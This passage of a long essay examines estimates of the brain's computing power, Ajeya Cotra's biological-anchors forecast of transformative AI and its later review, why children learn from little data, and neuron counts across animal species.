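Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

A spike is one firing of a neuron. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the possible results include these:

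- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- Middle: 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used that rate as an average. But each firing, or spike, uses energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings overstate the average rate.

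The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount. A computer can model that with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for the rise and fall of a spike's effect over several milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates at 40 FLOP, and for other complications. Carlsmith thinks 100 FLOP would probably cover learning as well. Gradient descent, for example, takes only a few times as much computation as running a network without training it.

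Each neuron must also decide when to fire. Since the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, this looks like a minor expense. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, while a program may have to update each neuron at every time step. The cost then depends on the neuron model:

| Model of one neuron | Calculation | Total for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit of an artificial network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
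| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | About 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | About 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

These totals happen to span the same range as those for synapses. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

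Carlsmith's range is sensitive to how he counts synaptic updates. If a program had to update every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. He also assumes that the brain's other forms of signalling add little. Glial cells, which support neurons and may process some information, are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate puts a glial cell's energy use at 3% of a neuron's. Many chemical signals spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once, so a program could probably represent them with little computation. Carlsmith says this part of his argument relies heavily on experts' views of what is important.

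He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks. This central figure lies in the middle of the mechanistic range. He sees less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### How much does one neuron compute?

The strongest reason to doubt the lower figures is the behavior of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and signals that arrive close together can have a larger effect than they would separately. Simple models leave this out and represent dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

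David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They took a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and fed random signals into its synapses. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated cell would fire and what its voltage would be. Small networks failed, but a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond to incoming signals in a complicated way, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith discusses the 2020 preprint. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers.

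Carlsmith estimated the cost of the seven-layer network. In the first layer, each of 128 channels combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, and the six later layers combine 128 channels in the same way:

(1,278 × 35 × 128) + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9.2 × 10⁶ multiplications per millisecond

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so this is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

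The experiment shows that a detailed model of a neuron behaves in a more complicated way than a unit in an artificial network, but not how much of that complexity the brain uses. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their networks to match another simulation, not a living cell, and they described their network's size as an upper limit that others might lower. In *The ELM Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters instead of millions.

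Imitating a neuron is also a different task from doing its job. Carlsmith points out that although predicting a hurricane's path takes a supercomputer, a hurricane can't necessarily do everything a supercomputer can. He makes a similar point about Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that can each switch about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP for each possible switch and conclude that replacing it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates based on counting spikes and synapses could be too high for the same reason. Researchers have found that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. But an estimate would be too low if its model left out something the brain relies on.

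Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested why modeling dendrites might take little extra computation. They branch like a tree, so each incoming signal passes through only one branch at a time. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a single nonlinear operation (one whose output is not proportional to its input) at 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, and combining the results in the cell body raises the total only to 1,120 FLOP. This argument works if the program processes every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith's main calculation assumes, updating a few hundred branches every millisecond could still increase the computation a hundredfold or more.

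Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very skeptical that a neuron could do it.

### Byrnes's lower figure and the problem of memory

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, considers even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. He thinks only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second, and that a program would not need to copy each one. Ten neighbouring synapses may act as a single useful connection. Around 100 neurons in the cortex form a minicolumn, a tightly connected group whose function a chip might perform in a few steps. A programmer can also choose whatever arrangement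 suits the hardware, without having to build everything from cells as the brain does.

Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3. He guesses that running GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas perform in 0.3 seconds, and he thinks the two accomplish a roughly comparable amount of useful thinking. If so, the brain gets no more out of each operation than a language model does. But the comparison assumes that GPT-3's output is worth about as much as a moment of human thought, and readers who think GPT-3 understood far less than a person does will reject that assumption.

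Moravec's figure is close to the speed of the RTX 4090, but the card has far too little memory to meet his estimate. He allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes in total. The card holds 24 gigabytes, so storing that much would take more than 4,000 cards. If a program has to fetch one byte for each of 10¹⁴ spikes per second, it needs 100 times the roughly 10¹² bytes per second that one card can read from its memory. The card also reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most neurons are silent at any moment, so a program that represented them as zeros in such tables would waste most of its operations.

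Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less than 100 terabytes. He thinks a synapse count overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, partly because the brain may need many synapses to store one piece of knowledge that it uses in many calculations. His critics answer that compactly stored knowledge can be slower to use. A standard language model uses all of its parameters for every token, while the brain activates only a small part of a much larger network. They may both be right, since a smaller memory could be enough if the machine does more arithmetic each time it uses that memory, but then the low estimate for FLOP/s no longer applies.

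Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that a machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and he warns against using his figures to decide whether a particular computer could match a brain. In a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Moravec likewise said that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second.

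### The brain compared with current hardware

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. It has up to 192 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from it. The number of chips needed to match a brain depends on which requirement one considers:

| Requirement | Amount | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³ FLOP/s | Less than 1% of one |
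| Speed, his central figure | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About half of one |
| Speed, high end of the range | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | About 45 |
| Speed, the seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | About 890,000 |
| Memory, one byte per synapse | 10¹⁴ bytes | About 520 |
| Data movement, one byte per spike at a synapse | 10¹⁴ bytes per second | About 13 |

Programs usually run well below a chip's peak speed, so the number of chips needed in practice would be higher. Even so, if Carlsmith's central figure is right, one chip has enough arithmetic speed to match a brain, and memory is the harder requirement by a factor of about a thousand.

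A large cluster exceeds most of these estimates. By 2025 Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by Musk's AI company xAI, had about 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, with a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times Carlsmith's central figure and 2,000 times the top of his mechanistic range, but only a tenth of what would be needed to model every neuron with the seven-layer network. The comparison therefore depends on how much computation a single neuron performs, which is disputed.

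The lower estimates also suggest that OpenAI had brain-scale hardware when Sutskever asked for more in July 2017. Good GPUs at the time ran at about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so OpenAI's 600 had a combined speed of roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level program, OpenAI cannot have been held back by a lack of speed to run one.

### What enough hardware means

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks could replace the steel might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design could need far fewer. Similarly, estimates of the brain's computing power can show that some amount of hardware is enough in principle, but not that AI requires that much.

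The estimates also assume that the right software is available, but it has been hard to write even for the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, because researchers still did not know enough about what each cell does.

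Today's AI developers avoid this problem by training networks instead of copying brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power don't show whether a trained network would use a given amount of hardware as well as the brain does. Training a network also takes far more computation than using it once. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times what it uses to classify one picture. A defender of the compute-bottleneck thesis can therefore accept that a single chip could run a human-level mind and still argue that training one takes an enormous computer.

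## From the brain's computing power to a training budget

Carlsmith estimates that running a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Training takes far more compute. Training Chinchilla took as much as the finished model would use to process 4.2 trillion tokens. To estimate the compute needed to train a brain, a forecaster has to decide what counts as its training. It could be the years in which one person grows up, or the hundreds of millions of years in which brains evolved. These two choices give training budgets that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

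### The compute of one lifetime

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The choice of age makes little difference, since stopping at 18 would cut the total by less than half. The assumed brain speed matters much more, since Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives lifetime totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

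AI training runs have exceeded most of this range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI trained Grok 4 (2025) with about 5 × 10²⁶. These are 20 and 500 times the central lifetime figure, and Grok 4's total also exceeds the high figure. A lifetime of brain computation would exceed Grok 4's training only if every neuron needs something like Beniaguev's seven-layer network, which would raise the lifetime figure to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

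This counts against a simple form of the sufficiency claim, that existing methods would produce human abilities if given as much compute as a growing brain uses. GPT-4 was given 20 times as much and still could not learn a job by doing it for a few weeks. This doesn't refute Sutskever's version, because he expected researchers with enough hardware to find better algorithms, and they still may. It doesn't refute the necessity claim either, because only a human-level system trained with much less compute than a brain uses in a lifetime could do that, and these models used more.

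### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra also thought 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little. She asked how much compute researchers would need to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020, after two to five years of work on the design. She called a model transformative if its effect would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which she described in AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as tenfold faster economic growth. She based her answer on six biological comparisons, or anchors.

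For the lifetime anchor, Cotra raised the budget a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, because existing models had needed far more experience than a person gets in one lifetime. GPT-3 had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a network must first learn. Cotra called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. She then lowered the probability of budgets below 10²⁷ FLOP, because companies could already afford some of them and would presumably have trained a transformative model if those budgets were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

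Three anchors start from the size of the brain and extrapolate from existing neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person takes in during one second. For text, a subjective second covers three or four words. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model predicting the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one learning how to master new skills might not get it for months. D is the number of data points, which depends on the number of parameters. Networks perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so Cotra could estimate the number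 of parameters from F. She got about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median for D as 22 trillion. With a short horizon of 32 seconds, the calculation is:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single numbers and got a median training budget of about 10³¹ FLOP. Longer horizons, of hours or years, raise the budget much further.

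The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, so perhaps engineers can search among equally compact designs. Cotra doubted this because mice have genomes of about the same size. By the same reasoning, a mouse-sized model that learns new video games should have cost only a few million dollars to train, but nobody had produced one despite several attempts.

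The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later recalculated the total as 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

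| Anchor | Median budget in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 20 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20,000 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 200 billion | 15% |
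| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | 10% |

Cotra was therefore 90% confident that an amount of compute no greater than evolution's would be enough. Her best evidence was that engineers had already done much better than natural selection. AlphaStar played StarCraft II at the level of top human players, and all of its training used about as much compute as her model assigns to a hundredth of a second of evolution. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that simulating a world comparable to the one animals lived in could take far more compute than simulating their nervous systems. AlphaStar's success does not answer that objection, because a computer game takes little compute to simulate.

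Adjusting for engineers' inefficiency is also difficult. To do this, Cotra drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most such comparisons would have given nearly the same result 20 years earlier or later. They therefore cannot show how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

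### From budgets to dates

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra forecast when a company could afford each budget. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her main assumptions:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the necessary compute every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

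Cotra started from a $1 billion training run in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, very close to the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The match is partly luck, because in 2022 Cotra concluded that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar had been almost ten times too low. If so, the largest run of 2025 must have cost well under $1 billion.

The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A comment on *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), which links to the update, puts her probability by 2030 at about 15%.

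Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had imagined one that could do almost all the work of remote employees, including scientists, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. This made long horizons less important, since programming gives quick feedback. She also gave more weight to a budget for simply enlarging language models to about the size of a brain. Chinchilla had the opposite effect, because it implied that a network of a given size needs more data than she had assumed.

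*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of its inputs with Epoch AI's data. Crox also assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, which extended the framework to include AI systems that speed up AI research. Both forecasters were fairly accurate on spending and prices. But they expected effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold per year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Compounded over ten years, that difference is a factor of more than 50,000.

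Most of the error came from the forecast for algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Crox's figure is 3 times. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate because she thought broad abilities would be harder to improve than scores on one test. She also wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

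With the new inputs, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong too. The anchors have had only one partial test. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, five years of progress multiply effective compute by 243, so matching Grok 4's training with 2020 algorithms would take roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, and economic growth has not increased tenfold. The short-horizon median is about 80 times higher. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold per year, the largest training runs will reach that median in 2027 and the middle-horizon median around the end of 2030.

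### Do the anchors say anything about dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in late 2021, in an essay written as a dialogue. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. In his view, the compute AGI requires depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. They might need little if they understand it deeply, but even an enormous amount might not help if they don't understand it at all.

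Yudkowsky also thought the method had a poor record. In 1988, Moravec had used his estimate of the brain's speed to predict human-level AI around 2010. In passages that Alexander reviewed in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. He expected AGI well before 2050 because researchers would keep looking for better methods than the one whose computing needs Cotra had estimated.

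Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes. He replied to Yudkowsky that its main use was to set a limit on how late AI would arrive. If a crude and expensive method will work by a certain year, AI should arrive by about that year, whichever method gets there first. This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers won't build AI the way Cotra describes. But it assumes that the crude method would work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. It also doesn't justify 2050 as a best guess, because a date that developers will probably beat is too late to be the median.

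Alexander defended Cotra's bet that progress would be smooth and measurable in effective compute. He argued that up to early 2026 it mostly had been, and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that 2050 was too late.

Cotra's success with spending and prices does not show that her anchors are right, because neither input depends on the brain. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates. This is because effective compute grows so fast. At 3.6-fold per year, a thousandfold error in the budget moves the date by only about five years. Growth at that rate would cover the whole gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors in about 31 years, or about 17 at the faster rate.

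Yudkowsky's claim that the anchors carry no information is therefore too strong. Someone who accepts that the training compute required probably lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and that growth will continue, can narrow the date to a few decades. The anchors cannot narrow it much further, because we cannot determine from any biological measurement which of them is right.

### Why children need so little text

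A child hears on the order of 10⁸ words while growing up. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, over 100,000 times as many. Cotra extrapolated from existing networks, so she assumes that a brain-sized network would also need far more data than a child does. Whether her budgets apply to a better system depends on why children can learn from so much less.

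Children hear far fewer words than Chinchilla was trained on, but their brains do a comparable amount of computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in ten years, half of Chinchilla's training compute. That is 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each word heard, 7,000 times what Chinchilla's training used per token. Most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other tasks, but the brain may still need less data because it does more computation on each example.

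Experiments that limit models to roughly as much language as a child hears support this to some extent. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words. On the competition's tests, which mainly cover grammar and basic language understanding, the first winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These winners had gone through their training text hundreds of times. After the 2024 round, the organisers reported that entries with more training compute tended to do better. Learning from little data can therefore still take a lot of compute. But the winning models did not acquire a ten-year-old's knowledge or common sense, so these results explain only part of the gap.

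The brain's size may also help. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach the same error with fewer tokens, and the brain has far more synapses than Chinchilla has parameters. However, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's error implies that even an infinitely large network trained on 10⁸ tokens would have about ten times Chinchilla's avoidable error. This estimate is a long extrapolation, and the formula covers only one type of network reading each text about once.

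If size does explain the gap, brain-sized networks might need much less data than Cotra assumed, and her budgets would be too high. Another reader of her 2022 update concluded instead from the same trade-off that evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data, because an animal can't double its experience without living longer or taking in more per second. A machine with plenty of text could then reach human ability with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, which would weaken the case for using the brain's size as a target.

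Children also see, hear and touch. By one estimate in the same discussion, a person receives 10¹⁵ bits of sensory input over 10⁹ seconds. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contain about 6 × 10¹² bits, even at a generous 20 bits per token. By this measure people receive more data than GPT-3 did, though what they see changes little from one moment to the next. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded from one child's head-mounted camera. The network learned to match many words to objects, choosing the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

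That shows that a child's view of the world contains usable information about words, but not that vision accounts for the child's advantage. Blind children learn to speak fluently, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, became a successful author. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Even if sensory data does explain the advantage, the lifetime estimate would not change, because the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already includes processing what it sees and hears. The comparison between words and tokens, however, would have left out most of the child's data.

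The brain may also have a better learning rule than gradient descent. Children choose what to look at, ask questions and test their guesses, while a language model is trained on whatever text it is given. Cotra disagreed with readers who took EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as evidence that machines already learn as efficiently as people. She said a person needs perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to see what is going on in such a game. The comparison is a little unfair, since the person has already spent years watching objects move. Nobody has isolated a biological learning rule that closes the gap, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly that the others seem incomplete. If it is right, the lifetime estimate could be about the right training budget for a machine, but only once researchers find the rule. Until then, adding hardware to existing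 methods would be an expensive way to make up for not having it.

The remaining possibility is that evolution did part of the training. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning by the individual. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. On this view, a newborn brain resembles a trained network that needs some adjustment, and the lifetime estimate includes the adjustment but leaves out the earlier training.

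Zador also calculated that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador concluded that the genome instead stores rules for growing circuits, since a short rule can specify a great many connections. Some of Cotra's readers saw the same gap as evidence that nearly everything in the brain comes from experience.

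Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether such compression is possible in artificial networks. They trained small networks to generate the connections of larger ones. The small networks had far fewer parameters than the larger networks had connections. On some tasks, the generated networks, before any training, performed almost as well as fully trained ones. So a small genome could in principle pass on useful abilities, although the experiment does not show how much of human learning depends on them.

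This explanation weakens the inference from a brain's lifetime computation to a training budget more than the other explanations for the learning gap do. If evolution supplied the decisive structure, 10²⁴ FLOP covers only the last stage, and the total compute required could be anywhere up to the evolution anchor. But engineers may not have to repeat evolution's computation. The inherited part fits into less than a gigabyte, and anyone who worked out what it contains could build it into a network directly. Language models may already get some of it indirectly, from text written by people whose brains evolution had shaped.

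## Neuron counts and ability across species

The ant in Sutskever's courtroom comparison has roughly 250,000 neurons and the cat about 1.2 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many. Comparing two such different animals shows little about how closely ability follows neuron count, but researchers have counted neurons in more than 200 vertebrate species, which allows a better test.

### Moravec's argument from natural history

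In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) used evidence from animals to argue for bigger computers. He noted that intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans descend from an early animal with only a simple net of nerves, but octopuses separately developed large brains and eyes that form images. He described a film in which an octopus tries several times to reach a lobster in a sealed fishbowl, then pulls out the cork. Birds evolved some of the same mental abilities as mammals using different parts of the brain. Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people sometimes assume.

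He also ranked nervous systems by the number of neurons that each way of life requires:

- 100 for most animals that stay in one place
- 1,000 for slugs and worms
- 1 million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee
- 1 billion for vision that forms images
- 100 billion for intelligence close to a human's

Hans Moravec estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in a decade. He compared AI with aviation, where "with enough power anything will fly".

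Later neuron counts don't fit the upper end of Moravec's ranking. A mouse sees images with about 70 million neurons, and an octopus has only about half a billion. Moravec thought some birds were as intelligent as the highest mammals, but a raven has about two billion neurons. The history of flight also supports him less than he suggests. In 1903 Samuel Langley's full-size aircraft, with an engine of about 50 horsepower, crashed into the Potomac twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with 12 horsepower, after years of work on wings, propellers and control.

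The repeated evolution of intelligence is better evidence. It shows that more than one brain structure can produce intelligence, so human intelligence is less likely to have depended on a single accident. It doesn't show that a larger machine would be enough, because each of these brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

### How researchers count neurons

The older method, stereology, works on thin slices of brain. Researchers count the cells in small, randomly placed frames and scale up to the whole region. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative, the isotropic fractionator, which she discusses in MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied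 it to half a whale brain:

1. They cut the tissue into blocks, 148 of them for the cortex.
2. They ground each block in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact.
3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow and shook the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They then counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and scaled up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gave the number of cells.
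4. They added an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons. The share of nuclei that it marked gave the number of neurons.

Mixing matters because neurons are unevenly distributed. Their density varied almost fourfold between blocks of grey matter from the whale's cortex. The two methods can agree well. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports 658 million neurons in one region of the chimpanzee cortex with the fractionator and 695 million with stereology.

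Small samples are a bigger weakness. The figure of 86 billion neurons for humans comes from four men, and Goriely calculates that the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies of the human cortex with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between a human and a cat, but they make it unclear whether the human cortex has 1.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's or more than three times as many.

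The table also uses data from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) for the cat, and from a 2016 study of birds by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. Birds and insects have no cortex like a mammal's, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent. This is the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, in birds and the mushroom bodies, which handle much of their learning, in insects.

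| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | About 1 million | About 0.3 million |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Raven, a large crow | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion, estimated from brain size | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (12.8 billion in an older count) |
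| Long-finned pilot whale | No count | 37.2 billion by stereology, about 3 billion by prediction |

### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Biologists long tried to explain human intelligence by the size of the brain relative to the body. A human brain is seven to eight times as heavy as expected for a mammal of our weight. But Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, points out that capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas on this measure but do worse on cognitive tests. Absolute brain size predicts ability better within primates but fails across larger groups. A capuchin, with a 52-gram brain, behaves far more flexibly than a capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain.

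Neuron counts explain why the capybara's larger brain doesn't make it more capable than the capuchin. As mammals evolve larger brains, their neurons usually become larger and more thinly spread, but this happens much less in primates. According to the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is only 12 times as heavy in primates, but about 38 times as heavy in other mammals. The capuchin, a primate, therefore has more than twice as many neurons as the capybara.

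Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain follows the primate rule. It has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight, and the cortex contains 19% of them, a share similar to that in other mammals. Humans stand out because they have the largest primate brain. This is the best biological support for the compute-bottleneck thesis, because it suggests that evolution got from an ape's abilities to ours mostly by adding more of the same cells. However, the fit is loose for the cortex, where a later primate formula predicts 24.5 billion neurons from our brain weight, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion counted. A brain with the expected number of neurons could also have them connected in a new way.

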